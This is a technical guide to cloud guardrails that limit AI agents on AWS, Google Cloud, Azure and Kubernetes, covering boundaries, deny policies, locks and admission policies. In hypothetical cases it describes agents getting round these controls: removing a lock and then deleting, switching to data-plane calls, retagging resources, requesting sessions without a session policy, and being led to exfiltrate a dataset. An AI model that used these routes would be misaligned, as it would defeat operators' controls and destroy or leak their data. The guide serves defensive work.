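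Adding a boundary to an agent's role can also cut off access that the agent legitimately had. Some resource policies use an element called NotPrincipal to deny access to everyone except a list of principals. AWS warns that such a statement always denies a user or role that has a boundary, even one on the list. It recommends replacing NotPrincipal with a condition on the principal's identifier.

### Session policies

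A session policy narrows a role's permissions for one session. The program that assumes the role passes the policy with its request for temporary credentials, and the credentials it receives permit only what both the role and the session policy allow. If T is what the session policy permits, G ∩ B in the last formula becomes G ∩ B ∩ T. Grants made directly to the session bypass T as well as B.

In AWS's sample code for agents, a program assumes a role called AgentDataRole and passes ReadOnlyAccess, a ready-made AWS policy, as the session policy. For the next hour, the credentials can read whatever the role can read, but they can't change or delete anything, even if the role can. A program can also write its own session policy, for example one that covers a single bucket.

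Read-only access prevents deletion but can still expose data and credentials. IAMTrail's *ReadOnlyAccess* (2026), a page that tracks changes to the policy, counts 3,061 actions in the version of October 30, 2026. They include reading any file in S3, any table in the database service DynamoDB, and the settings of Lambda functions, where developers often keep passwords and keys. An agent that found a working key there could use it to act as a different principal, to which neither the session policy nor the boundary would apply. A session policy limited to a particular bucket or table is much safer.

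### Off-the-shelf assistants and custom agents

AWS distinguishes agents that a company can only configure, such as the coding assistants Kiro and Claude Code, from agents whose code the company controls.

| | Off-the-shelf assistant | Custom agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the credential | The developer, in a configuration file | The company, in the agent's code and infrastructure settings |
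| When the company can narrow it | Before the assistant starts | At each tool call |
| Available limits | Dedicated roles, boundaries and SCPs | The same, plus session policies |
| Main weakness | The developer may choose a role without a boundary | The code may request too broad a session, or none |

For off-the-shelf assistants, AWS recommends creating roles specifically for agents, with fewer permissions than the equivalent human roles, and having the security team set boundaries on them. It also suggests tagging these roles so the team can list them across accounts and find any without a boundary.

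A custom agent's code can request a session with narrower permissions for each tool call, such as one that can only read the relevant table for a reporting tool, or only update one application for a deployment tool. On Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for hosting agents, the agent's starting role applies to everything it does. The service has no setting to narrow that role for a single call, so the code has to request the narrower sessions itself. AWS suggests using the starting role mainly to request these sessions and for routine needs such as writing logs.

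AWS calls session policies the strongest enforcement model because they can fit permissions to each tool call. They are the most precise option, but they depend on the agent's code to apply them. If the model can also run its own commands in the same environment, it may be able to reach the starting credentials and request a session with no session policy, which would give it AgentDataRole's full permissions. A permissions boundary on AgentDataRole would still apply, so session policies are best combined with one.

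The company can get some of the same precision for an off-the-shelf assistant by running its own Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. The server's code can assume a role the company has chosen and add a session policy to every call it makes. This doesn't cover commands the assistant runs in a shell.

A permission boundary applies to every use of a role, so if a developer and an agent share one, a boundary that stops the agent from deleting databases also stops the developer. Loosening it for the developer also loosens it for the agent. Giving the agent a separate role avoids the problem. For companies that can't do this, AWS suggests conditions that apply only to calls made through its managed MCP servers.

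AWS may soon make separation easier with IAM for agents, previewed in December 2026, which gives each agent its own identity. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) cautions that an agent running under a broad role still has that role's access, whatever its identity is called.

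## Deny policies, access boundaries and constraints on Google Cloud

A Google Cloud customer arranges projects in folders under an organization, much as an AWS customer arranges accounts in OUs. Administrators grant access through allow policies, which give a principal a role (a named bundle of permissions) on an organization, folder, project or single resource. A role on a folder covers every project in it. An agent usually acts as the developer who started it or as a service account, which is an identity for software. Either may have a role on a whole folder simply because someone wanted to avoid granting it project by project.

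Four kinds of guardrail can limit what that role achieves:

| Guardrail | Attaches to | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principal access boundary | A set of principals | Which projects, folders and organizations they can reach |
| Deny policy | An organization, folder or project | Which permissions principals can use on anything in it |
| Organization policy | An organization, folder or project | How anyone may configure the resources in it |
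| VPC Service Controls perimeter | A group of projects | Which requests and data may cross its edge |

Google Cloud describes its permission system, IAM, as checking each request in three stages. IAM first checks whether the principal's access boundaries include the resource. It then looks for a deny policy that forbids the permission, on the resource or anywhere above it in the resource hierarchy, and finally for an allow policy that grants it. In practice, IAM evaluates all three policy types at once and combines the results, but the outcome is the same because any of them can block the request.

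Let E be the resources that the principal's boundaries include, and V the permissions that boundaries are able to block. A request to use permission a on resource r gets through this check if

(r ∈ E or a ∉ V), no deny rule matches, and some allow policy grants a on r

Organization policies and perimeters are separate checks, which can still stop a request that meets all three requirements.

### A rule against deleting production projects

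In an example from Google Cloud's *Deny policies*, a company tags its projects as dev, test or prod and wants only the group project-admins to be able to delete the production ones. It attaches a deny policy with this rule to the organization:

```json
{
  "deniedPrincipals": ["principalSet://goog/public:all"],
  "deniedPermissions": ["cloudresourcemanager.googleapis.com/projects.delete"],
  "exceptionPrincipals": ["principalSet://goog/group/project-admins@example.com"],
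  "denialCondition": {
    "expression": "resource.matchTag('12345678/env', 'prod')"
  }
}
```

The denied principals are everyone on the internet, and the exception exempts the administrators. The condition limits the rule to projects with the prod tag. A fifth field, which this rule doesn't need, exempts individual permissions. A company could use that field to deny every permission on folders except those for listing and viewing them.

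Two employees, Bola and Kiran, have a role that lets them delete projects, but only Kiran belongs to project-admins. Bola can delete only dev and test projects. Kiran can delete any project, so an agent running as Kiran could delete production projects.

Google's example assumes that every project has a tag. If someone forgets to tag a new production project, the condition is false and Bola can delete it. Another example on the same page avoids this by denying deletion unless the project has the test tag. The choice of condition changes several outcomes:

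| Project | Bola, if the rule covers "tagged prod" | Bola, if the rule covers "not tagged test" | Kiran, under either rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tagged prod | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Tagged dev | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Tagged test | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| No tag | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

The second condition is safer for agents because a missing tag leaves the project protected. Both conditions depend on restricting who can change tags. If Bola's agent can change a production project's tag to "test", it can then delete the project.

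The rule also covers only the deletion of whole projects. An agent whose roles allow it could still delete individual databases in a project, so the company would have to deny those permissions as well.

Because the rule names everyone on the internet, it covers employees and outsiders alike, whereas an AWS service control policy (SCP) doesn't reach outsiders.

IAM evaluates each deny policy independently, and a more permissive policy on a project cannot override a denial inherited from a folder or the organization. Companies can therefore grant a role widely and deny some of its permissions where they would be dangerous. In another of Google's examples, a group called eng can manage service account keys throughout a folder, but a deny policy on the project example-prod stops its members from creating or deleting keys there. A smaller group, eng-prod, is exempt. The same rule would prevent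 an agent with eng's permissions from creating a new long-lived credential for itself in the production project.

### Failed conditions and future permissions

If IAM can't evaluate a deny rule's condition, it applies the rule as though the condition were true. A fault in reading tags would therefore stop Bola from deleting even a test project, while Kiran, as an exempt principal, could still delete it. Legitimate work may fail for reasons unrelated to the policy's purpose. For a rule against deletion, this is usually a good tradeoff because someone can retry a blocked deletion later but may not be able to reverse a completed one.

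For some services, Google Cloud lets administrators deny a permission group, which is a pattern with a wildcard in it. A pattern can cover one type of resource, a whole service, or every permission in a service that ends in a particular verb. If the service later adds a permission that matches the pattern, the rule denies it automatically.

A pattern still depends on how Google names permissions. In the Cloud Key Management Service, for example, the permission to destroy a version of an encryption key ends in "destroy", so a pattern for "delete" would not match it. Administrators can use only the patterns that Google lists.

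### Permissions that no rule can deny

The more serious gap is that administrators can deny only the permissions on a list that Google maintains. In about October 2025, Sonrai Security, a cloud security vendor, counted roughly 12,000 permissions that a customer could grant, but only about 5,000 of them could appear in a deny policy. Google has slowly been adding the rest. The count doesn't show how many of the missing permissions are destructive, so a company has to check whether the list covers each action it wants to block.

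Deny policies don't support some permissions that affect the tags on which conditions rely. In *Can't find service account delete tag binding permission in deny policy list*, a post on Google's forum, the user jpcusp wanted to stop someone from removing tags from service accounts and found no way to deny it. The reply suggested narrower roles, which again leaves the company relying on correct grants.

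Deny policies also use a longer form of permission names than roles and logs do. An administrator can usually convert a short name by replacing its first dot with ".googleapis.com/", but for the permission to delete projects, "resourcemanager" must also become "cloudresourcemanager". Sonrai Security says that error logs give the short name whether the cause is a deny policy or a missing grant. An agent or engineer may therefore conclude that the role needs another permission, but adding it won't help if a deny policy is the cause.

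Each organization, folder or project can have up to 500 deny policies, which together can contain up to 500 rules. Conditions can test only resource tags and, for tools on Google's own MCP servers, some special attributes, so a deny rule can't depend on the time of day or the caller's network address. Schmidt (2025) points out in *Just say no* that a company can't attach a deny policy to a single database or bucket. It has to attach the policy to the project, or to a folder or organization above it.

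### Access boundaries and how they combine

By default, a principal can access any resource on Google Cloud, including another company's, if someone grants it a role there. A principal access boundary limits the principal to resources in a list of projects, folders or organizations. According to Google Cloud's *Principal access boundary policies*, an administrator binds the boundary to a principal set, such as all the service accounts and agent identities in a project. A company can use a boundary to keep its agents inside a test project even if somebody later gives them a role in production.

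An access boundary can't allow reading while blocking deletion. An agent can do everything its roles permit in any project on the boundary's list, so the company still needs deny rules for those projects.

Several boundaries on the same principal add up. If boundaries 1 to n list the resources E₁ to Eₙ, then for permissions that all of them can block,

E = E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ

Adding another boundary to a principal that already has one can widen its reach. Suppose the security team binds a boundary that lists only a test project to the agents' service accounts. To stop employees from copying data to other companies, a colleague then binds a boundary that lists the whole organization to everyone in it, including the service accounts. The agents are now eligible to reach production, even though each policy looks sensible on its own.

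The colleague could prevent this by adding a condition to the second binding that excludes the agents by name. Excluding all service accounts would be riskier, because any without another boundary would again be eligible to access every resource, as happens when a principal's last boundary is removed.

Like deny conditions, access boundaries block access when IAM can't evaluate them. This usually happens when a principal is new and its details are still spreading through Google's systems. An agent that creates a service account and uses it immediately may therefore get errors until those details have spread.

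Each boundary has an enforcement version, which determines the permissions it can block. Unlike permission groups, boundaries generally don't cover new permissions until they move to a newer version. In June 2026, Google Cloud's *Permissions that principal access boundary policies block* listed version 3 as the default and version 4 as the newest. Version 4 added services including Secret Manager, where companies keep passwords and keys. Under a version 3 boundary, an agent with a suitable role could still read secrets in a project that the boundary was meant to put out of reach. Administrators can choose automatic updates, but Google Cloud advises against this because principals may lose access unexpectedly.

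### Constraints on configuration

Organization policies limit how resources may be set up, no matter who sets them up. Each policy configures a constraint, such as a ban on creating service accounts or a limit on where new resources may be located, and the relevant service enforces it. Google defines managed constraints, which are replacing an older "legacy" set, and customers can write custom ones.

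A custom constraint specifies a type of resource, the operations to check, a condition on the resource's settings, and whether to allow or deny what matches. With an "allow" constraint, a request to create or update the resource succeeds only if the condition is true. Hemrajani's *What's new in IAM* put the number of supported products and services at more than 130 after Google's 2026 Cloud Next conference.

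Custom constraints can't block deletion. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* reference includes a DELETE operation but marks it "Not supported". Custom constraints can still reduce the damage an agent does, for example by restricting the machines it creates or the roles that anyone can give it. Schmidt's sample configuration includes a custom constraint against using the Owner role, one of Google's broadest, so an engineer troubleshooting a permission error can't fix it by making the agent an owner.

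New constraints usually aren't retroactive. According to Google Cloud, an existing resource that violates a new policy stays as it is until someone fixes it, so that a policy change doesn't shut down a working business. A company that introduces the constraint on Owner roles should therefore also check for existing owners.

Google Cloud's *Organization Policy Service release notes* list constraints that Google enforces by default in every organization created since May 3, 2024, including bans on creating and uploading service account keys. These keys are long-lived credentials that an agent could find in a file and reuse. Organizations created earlier have to turn the constraints on themselves.

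### Perimeters around data

VPC Service Controls is meant to stop an agent that is allowed to read data from sending it somewhere it shouldn't go. A VPC, or virtual private cloud, is a customer's private network in the cloud. A company draws a perimeter around its projects and the Google services they use, then writes ingress and egress rules that specify which requests may cross it.

*Securing agentic AI with perimeter guardrails* (Bhangale, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who gets an agent to copy a dataset from BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, into an outside project. The agent's service account has permission, and to a firewall the copy looks like ordinary encrypted traffic to BigQuery. VPC Service Controls checks the destination project and blocks the copy because that project is outside the perimeter.

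Bhangale, a product manager at Google, also says that a perimeter blocks an agent from sending data to an external web address. That claim needs qualifying because Xebia's *vpc service controls step by step guide* describes perimeters as protecting access to Google's own interfaces. If an ingress rule lets an agent on a developer's laptop read the data, the perimeter can't control where the laptop sends it next.

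A perimeter also does little to stop an agent from destroying resources. Google Cloud's *VPC Service Controls* product page notes that users can create, update and delete resources inside a perimeter, so an agent already working there can delete a database if its permissions allow it.

Google made perimeters easier to manage in 2026. According to Google Cloud's *VPC Service Controls release notes*, IAM roles in ingress and egress rules became generally available in April, and agent identities followed in June. *Google updates VPC Service Controls with new policy tools* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that since October companies can put whole folders in a perimeter, so that new projects in those folders are protected from the start. The same release added a tool that analyzes a blocked request and proposes a rule to allow it. Someone still has to decide whether the request was legitimate, because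 the tool could just as easily propose a rule that allows the BigQuery copy.

### Who can change each policy

A company grants most of the roles that control these guardrails at the organization level, which keeps them away from the people who run individual projects. Google documents the roles in *Deny access to resources*, *Create organization policies* and *Create and apply principal access boundary policies*.

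| Guardrail | Who can change it | What can weaken it without editing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principal access boundary | Principal Access Boundary Admin creates it; binding it takes Principal Access Boundary User and usually an administrator role over the principal set | A second, wider boundary |
| Deny policy | Deny Admin | A change to a tag that its condition tests |
| Organization policy | Organization Policy Administrator, whose role a company can limit to resources with a given tag | A policy on a folder or project that switches enforcement off |
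| Perimeter | Administrators of Access Context Manager, the service that holds perimeters | Moving a project out of a folder that the perimeter covers |

Organization policies are the easiest to undo locally. A delegated administrator, or an agent running with that administrator's credential, can set a constraint to "enforce: false" on a project, and the organization's policy stops applying there within about 15 minutes. Custom roles can also contain the permissions to edit guardrails, so a company should search for those permissions, such as iam.denypolicies.delete, as well as for the roles in the table.

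An access boundary can protect the other guardrails. If it lists only the agent's own projects and uses version 3 or later, it stops the agent from editing deny policies and organization policies attached to the folders and organization above, even if someone has mistakenly given the agent the roles to do so. It doesn't protect policies attached to the listed projects.

Agents may also be able to add deny policies. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* lists a tool that creates them on projects, though not on folders or organizations. An agent with the necessary permission could use it to protect a database, or could lock the company's own engineers out of a project, because the new policy would override every role they hold.

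## Resource locks and delete-blocking policies on Azure

Azure customers can't write a general-purpose deny rule like those on AWS and Google Cloud, but they can get part of the effect from resource locks and Azure Policy. Resource locks block changes to particular resources, and Azure Policy checks requests against an organization's rules. Both are separate from Azure's ordinary permissions, which come from roles. An Owner can do anything, including giving roles to others. A Contributor can manage resources but not access to them, and a User Access Administrator can manage access.

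Every Azure resource belongs to a resource group, and every resource group belongs to a subscription. Subscriptions can sit under management groups, much as AWS accounts sit in organizational units. A role assigned at one level applies to everything below it.

### Two levels of lock

Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* describes two lock levels that apply to all users and roles. CanNotDelete lets authorized users read and modify a resource but not delete it. ReadOnly also blocks modification, so even an Owner is limited to roughly what the Reader role allows.

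An administrator can lock a subscription, a resource group or a single resource. Resources inherit locks from the levels above, including resources that somebody adds later, and the most restrictive lock applies. If no lock counts as 0, CanNotDelete as 1 and ReadOnly as 2, then

effective lock on a resource = max(subscription's lock, resource group's lock, resource's own lock)

Deleting a resource group normally deletes everything in it, but if any resource in the group has a lock, Azure deletes nothing. Locking one database can therefore protect the whole group from a careless command, although an agent could still delete the unlocked resources one at a time.

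Management groups can't have locks, so a company with 40 subscriptions has to set locks in each one, and a new subscription has none until somebody adds them. Locks also don't stop anyone from canceling a subscription. If someone does, Azure deactivates the resources and waits before permanently deleting them, which gives the company some time to notice.

### Two ways to delete a file share

Locks apply only to control-plane requests, which go to Azure Resource Manager, the service at management.azure.com that customers use to manage resources. Locks don't affect requests sent directly to a storage account or database.

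Some operations exist on both sides. Suppose a company puts a CanNotDelete lock on a storage account that holds a file share, and an agent with the Contributor role decides that the share is obsolete. The agent can try to delete it in two ways:

| Call | Where it goes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File Shares - Delete | Azure Resource Manager (control plane) | Fails because of the lock |
| Delete Share | The storage account itself (data plane) | Succeeds |

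Microsoft recommends using the control plane call, but that advice helps only if the agent follows it. An agent that gets an error from the control plane call may well try the data plane call instead.

For the second call, the agent needs access to the data, which it can get by asking Azure Resource Manager for the account's keys. The keys give complete access to everything stored in the account. A CanNotDelete lock allows the request for keys, but a ReadOnly lock on the storage account blocks it and also prevents anyone from assigning new roles on the account or its containers. Even under a ReadOnly lock, an agent that already has a key or a suitable data role can still delete the share.

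Log Analytics, Azure's service for storing and searching logs, has a similar gap. A CanNotDelete lock on a Log Analytics workspace doesn't block purges of its data. Preventing them again requires correcting the grants, in this case by removing the Data Purger role.

### Side effects

Locks can also block routine work, because some operations that don't seem to change or delete anything require a request that the lock forbids. For example, ReadOnly locks block POST requests (web requests that submit data) to Azure Resource Manager, and starting a virtual machine requires one.

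| Lock | Resource group it is on | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReadOnly | One with a virtual machine | Nobody can start or restart the machine |
| ReadOnly | One with an App Service plan, which supplies computing capacity for web apps | Nobody can scale the plan up or out |
| ReadOnly | One with an automation account | None of the account's scripts can start |
| CanNotDelete | The one that Azure Backup creates | Backups fail, because the service keeps at most 18 restore points and can't clear old ones |
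| CanNotDelete | One with an Azure Machine Learning workspace | Automatic scaling can't remove unused machines, which wastes resources |
| CanNotDelete | Any | Deployments fail once the group's history reaches 800, because Azure can't delete old entries |

Some of these failures appear long after somebody sets the lock. An agent investigating failed backups may correctly identify the lock as the cause and remove it. The backups would resume, but the resource group would lose its protection.

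A CanNotDelete lock on a resource or resource group also prevents the deletion of role assignments there. If an agent misbehaves and its role comes from an assignment on the locked group, an administrator has to remove the lock before revoking the role. A company that may need to cut off an agent quickly should rehearse these steps or have another way to disable the agent's identity.

These problems make ReadOnly locks best suited to infrastructure that rarely changes. *Azure Authorization*, a Journey of the Geek blog post, gives the example of ExpressRoute circuits, which connect a company's network to Azure and seldom need attention after setup.

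### An Owner can remove the lock first

Anyone with permission for Microsoft.Authorization/locks/* can remove a lock. Owners and User Access Administrators have it, as do some specialized roles. Microsoft's *What's new in Azure RBAC documentation* records the addition of one called Locks Contributor in February 2025. (RBAC, or role-based access control, is Azure's system of roles.)

An agent with the Owner role can therefore delete a locked database in two calls, one to remove the lock and one to delete the database. An agent that tries to delete a locked resource group can read in the error that the group is locked, so it can easily work out what to do. Agents may have the Owner role for ordinary reasons. According to Journey of the Geek, companies commonly give it to deployment pipelines because the pipelines have to assign roles to the services they deploy, and anyone who can change a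 pipeline's code could then make it remove a lock. Wiz's *Storm-0501 deploys cloud-based ransomware* describes human attackers who made themselves Owners across a victim's subscriptions and removed resource locks during a mass deletion.

A lock still keeps an agent from accidentally deleting a resource in one step, for example by running a cleanup script over the wrong resource group or mistaking the production database for the test one. The resulting error gives the agent a reason to reconsider and, if the agent reports it, gives someone time to intervene. A lock doesn't stop an agent with the Owner role that has decided the deletion is correct, because that role lets it remove the lock.

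The simplest improvement is to give the agent the Contributor role, which doesn't include permission to remove locks. If the agent needs to be an Owner, the company can make it Owner of a single resource group and place the lock on the subscription, where the agent's role doesn't apply. This doesn't work for an agent that is Owner of the whole subscription, because locks can't be placed any higher.

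A custom role that leaves out lock permissions is less reliable. Azure roles can list excluded actions under "notActions", but Journey of the Geek points out that this only subtracts them from that role. A second role can still grant them, and an agent that can assign roles may be able to give itself such a role.

Microsoft says that every action an agent takes in Azure Copilot, its own assistant for managing Azure, "honors existing policy, security, and RBAC controls". It says the agents also ask for explicit confirmation before making changes. That may help when an agent proposes removing a lock, if the person approving the change understands what the lock was for. An agent from another company that calls Azure directly has no confirmation step unless its developer adds one.

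### Azure Policy's deny and denyAction effects

An Azure Policy rule consists of a condition and an effect. An administrator writes the rule as a definition and then assigns it to a management group, subscription or resource group.

The deny effect blocks requests to create or update a resource whose properties break the rule, but it doesn't block deletion. For example, it could stop an agent from creating a storage account that is open to the internet or outside an approved list of regions. Microsoft describes layered policies as "cumulative most restrictive", so a lenient policy on one subscription can't override a deny from the management group above. According to Microsoft's *Azure Policy definitions effect basics*, Azure applies policies that modify a request before it evaluates deny. A request that would have failed may therefore succeed after another policy corrects it.

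Azure Policy added a separate effect, denyAction, to block deletion. In *Prevent accidental deletions at scale using Azure Policy*, kenieva (2022) announced the preview, described the effect as blocking requests "regardless of user permissions", and expected it to cover other actions later. It became generally available in September 2023, but Microsoft's April 2026 documentation still listed DELETE as the only supported action.

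A rule protecting production storage accounts could look like this:

```json
{
  "mode": "Indexed",
  "policyRule": {
    "if": {
      "allOf": [
        { "field": "type", "equals": "Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts" },
        { "field": "tags.environment", "equals": "prod" }
      ]
    },
    "then": {
      "effect": "denyAction",
      "details": {
        "actionNames": ["delete"],
        "cascadeBehaviors": { "resourceGroup": "deny" }
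      }
    }
  }
}
```

If an agent tries to delete a matching account, Azure returns a 403 (Forbidden) error. The "cascadeBehaviors" setting determines what happens if the agent deletes the whole resource group instead. *Quickstart* (jiayiwu, 2023) describes a similar rule for virtual machines. With "deny", Azure blocks the deletion and keeps everything in the group. With "allow", Azure deletes the group and all its resources, including the machine that the rule was supposed to protect.

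Microsoft gives "deny" as the setting's default, but also states that only policies with the setting in their rule block the deletion of a resource group, so it's safer to include it explicitly. The setting works only in "Indexed" mode, which covers resources that support tags and locations.

The outcome depends on what the agent deletes and what the rule covers:

| The agent deletes | The rule covers | Result |
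| --- | --- | --- |
| A resource | That resource | Blocked |
| A resource group | A resource in it that supports tags and locations | Depends on cascadeBehaviors |
| A resource group | A resource in it that doesn't support them | Deleted |
| A parent resource | Only its child | Both deleted |
| A child resource | Only its parent | Child deleted, parent survives |
| A subscription | Any resource in it | Deleted |

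The rows on parents and children matter for logging because a storage account's diagnostic setting, which controls where the account sends its logs, is an extension resource of that account. If a delete-blocking policy covers only diagnostic settings, an agent can still remove one by deleting the storage account. If it covers only storage accounts, the agent can delete the diagnostic setting directly. A CanNotDelete lock on the account would protect both, because extension resources inherit locks.

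The sample rule also has the same weakness as tag conditions on Google Cloud, because denyAction doesn't stop an agent from changing the tag before deleting the resource. A company can avoid this by putting its production subscriptions under one management group, removing the tag condition from the rule and assigning the rule to that group.

### Who can lift a denyAction policy

The main advantage of denyAction over a lock is that an administrator can assign it to a management group. An agent with the Owner role on a subscription can't remove an assignment made above that subscription, so it can't remove the protection and then delete the resource, as it could with a lock. An agent with the Owner role on the management group could still remove the assignment.

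Azure also lets administrators exempt a resource from a policy. An exemption would get around the rule, so creating one requires two permissions. According to Microsoft, the creator must be able to write exemptions on the resource and must have the exempt/Action permission on the policy assignment. The Owner role on a subscription grants the first permission, but not the second if the policy is assigned at the management group.

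Exemptions can have an expiry date, so an administrator can allow a planned deletion for an afternoon without needing to remember to restore the rule. They can also apply to particular users, groups or software identities. Microsoft's documentation from August 2026 no longer marks these identity-based exemptions as a preview. As with the exceptions on AWS and Google Cloud, exempting a person also exempts any agent using that person's credential.

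A few types of resource are outside denyAction altogether, to prevent administrators from locking themselves out:

- policy assignments
- deny assignments
- assignments made by Azure Blueprints, an older deployment service
- deployment stacks
- subscriptions
- locks

The last item means that a company can't use denyAction to stop an Owner from removing locks.

| | Resource lock | denyAction policy |
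| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest level | Subscription | Management group |
| Selects resources by | Where somebody places the lock | Location in the hierarchy, resource type, tags and other properties |
| Blocks | Deletion, or all control plane changes | Deletion only |
| Can exempt particular people | No | Yes |
| Who can lift it | Anyone with lock permissions at the level of the lock | Anyone who can change the assignment, or who has both permissions for an exemption |

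Journey of the Geek recommends denyAction policies to prevent deletion and locks to prevent modification. This is sensible for agents, but a denyAction policy alone doesn't stop an agent from damaging a resource by changing it. A company can use both on its most important resources, with the denyAction policy assigned at the management group as the stronger barrier to deletion.

### Deny assignments and deployment stacks

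Azure has something close to an explicit deny, called a deny assignment. Microsoft's *List Azure deny assignments* defines it as a set of actions that Azure blocks for certain principals even if a role grants those actions. It can cover everyone except specified principals. However, Azure creates and manages these assignments, and customers can't write them directly.

Azure often creates deny assignments to protect its own services. When a customer sets up a workspace in Synapse, a data analysis service, Azure puts a deny assignment on the resource group that holds the workspace's internal components. Nadessin (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer that even a subscription Owner can't remove it while the workspace exists. This protection is stronger than a lock, but Microsoft chooses which resources it covers.

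Customers can get deny assignments indirectly through deployment stacks. A stack is a group of resources that a company manages as a unit and describes in a template, which can be written in the Bicep language. Microsoft's *Create and deploy Azure deployment stacks in Bicep* lists two protective settings. DenyDelete blocks deletion of the stack's resources, and DenyWriteAndDelete also blocks changes to them. Both apply to everyone the company doesn't exclude. A further option extends the protection to child resources, such as databases on a database server.

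The deny assignment is stored with the stack, so Microsoft recommends keeping the stack one level above the resources it protects. An agent that is Owner of a resource group can't edit a stack stored at the subscription. The company can protect a subscription from its Owners by storing the stack at the management group above it.

Stacks have several gaps:

- They cover the control plane only.
- They protect only the resources named in the template. If the template creates a Kubernetes cluster, Azure also creates virtual machines to run it, and the deny setting doesn't cover them.
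- Deleting a whole resource group bypasses the deny assignments, a known issue that Microsoft still listed in April 2026. A lock on any resource in the group closes this gap for agents that can't remove locks.
- A stack can exclude at most five principals, although a group counts as one. Azure doesn't return an error for a longer list, so an administrator in sixth place might discover the limit only during an emergency.

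A stack can also delete resources. If somebody removes a resource from the template and updates the stack, Azure by default leaves the resource running and stops tracking it. With the setting "deleteAll", Azure deletes it instead, so an agent that can update the stack could destroy many resources with one faulty edit to the template. The Azure Deployment Stack Contributor role does little to prevent this, because it withholds only the permission to create or delete deny assignments.

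Microsoft may eventually let customers write their own deny assignments. A preview interface exists, but Dev_Admin (2026), a user on Microsoft's support forum, reported that Azure rejected an attempt to use it because the subscription wasn't eligible.

### Project liens on Google Cloud

Google Cloud's closest equivalent to an Azure lock is the lien, which blocks the deletion of a project until someone removes the lien. Google Cloud's *Protect projects with liens* lists projects.delete as the only permission a lien can restrict. A lien therefore can't stop an agent from deleting every database in the project, whereas an Azure lock can protect a single database.

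Liens are also easy to remove. Anyone with the permission resourcemanager.projects.updateLiens can delete one, so an agent that also has permission to delete projects can remove the lien and delete the project in two calls. A deny policy on the organization is harder for such an agent to bypass, because changing it requires an organization-level role.

Google Cloud automatically places a lien on a project when a company lets resources in other projects use that project's service accounts. The lien blocks deletion of the project, which could break software elsewhere. An agent looking for unused projects could easily miss that risk.

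## Admission controllers in Kubernetes

Service control policies, deny policies and resource locks apply only to calls to a cloud provider. An agent that restarts or resizes a company's applications often calls a Kubernetes cluster instead, so the cluster needs its own guardrails.

A cluster is a group of machines that run software in containers. Containers that belong together form a pod. Instead of starting pods one at a time, users usually create a Deployment, an object that names a program and the number of identical copies, or replicas, to keep running. A StatefulSet does the same for software that stores data, such as a database. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes a reconciliation loop that drives the cluster's actual state toward the state declared in these objects. If an agent changes a Deployment's replicas from 6 to 0, Kubernetes stops all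 six copies. Administrators divide a cluster into namespaces, each typically holding the objects of one team or application.

### From request to stored change

The API server, the program that receives every request to the cluster, handles a change in four steps:

1. Authentication matches the credential to a username. Software usually has a service account, whose username includes its namespace, as in "system:serviceaccount:agents:ops-agent".
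2. Authorization checks whether that user may make this kind of request, usually through role-based access control (RBAC).
3. Admission controllers examine the contents of the request. Mutating controllers can change the object, and validating controllers then accept or reject it.
4. The API server stores the object in etcd, the cluster's database, and Kubernetes starts to act on it.

Kubernetes RBAC rules can only grant permissions, not deny them. *KEP-5793*, a 2026 design proposal, rejected adding deny rules because they would require a significant redesign. So if an engineer gives an agent cluster-admin, the built-in role that permits everything, admission is the only one of these steps that can still block a harmful change.

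Admission also has more information to work with. An RBAC rule lists verbs, resources and namespaces, so these two requests look the same to it:

| | Reduce the web shop's checkout service | Shut it down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Username | system:serviceaccount:agents:ops-agent | system:serviceaccount:agents:ops-agent |
| Verb | patch | patch |
| Resource | deployments/scale | deployments/scale |
| Namespace | shop | shop |
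| Replicas requested | 3 | 0 |

RBAC doesn't read the body of a request, which contains the number of replicas. If two requests differ only in that number, a company using RBAC alone has to allow both or neither. An admission rule can allow one and reject the other.

### A policy for agents, line by line

Kubernetes has a built-in way to write such rules, called ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, which has been stable since version 1.30. The rules are short expressions in the Common Expression Language (CEL), and the API server evaluates them itself. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes the following policy for agents as part of a larger design, which has no measurements behind it yet. The error messages are left out here and the comments are new:

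```yaml
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail      # if the policy itself breaks, reject
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:         # the kinds of request to check
    - apiGroups: ["apps"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      resources: ["deployments", "deployments/scale",
                  "statefulsets", "statefulsets/scale"]
      # creating, changing and deleting
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE", "DELETE"]
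  matchConditions:         # the callers to check
  - name: only-agent-identities
    expression: "request.userInfo.username.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:agents:')"
  validations:             # every line below must be true
  # 1. stay out of system and agent namespaces
  - expression: "!request.namespace.startsWith('kube-') && request.namespace != 'agents'"
  # 2. delete nothing
  - expression: "request.operation != 'DELETE'"
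  # 3. never scale to zero
  - expression: "request.operation == 'DELETE' || !has(object.spec.replicas) || object.spec.replicas > 0"
```

The resource rules select changes to Deployments and StatefulSets. The two entries ending in "/scale" are subresources, which are separate addresses that scaling commands use to change the number of replicas without sending the whole object.

The match condition limits the policy to service accounts in the namespace "agents". If the condition is false, the API server skips the policy. Without the final colon, the condition would also match accounts in a namespace called "agents-test".

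The first validation keeps agents out of namespaces that start with "kube-", which hold the cluster's own components, and out of the namespace where the agents run. The second forbids deletion. The third requires at least one replica, but it accepts an object that doesn't give a number, because a Deployment without one gets a single replica by default. This third validation checks for a deletion first because, according to Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, the incoming object is null in a delete request. CEL stops evaluating an "or" once one part is true, so it never reads a replica count from an object that doesn't exist.

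The failure setting covers errors, such as an expression that tries to read a missing field, but doesn't affect a validation that evaluates to false. With "Fail", the default, an error is treated as a failed validation, while "Ignore" lets the request through. The same applies to errors in the match condition, according to the Kubernetes API reference.

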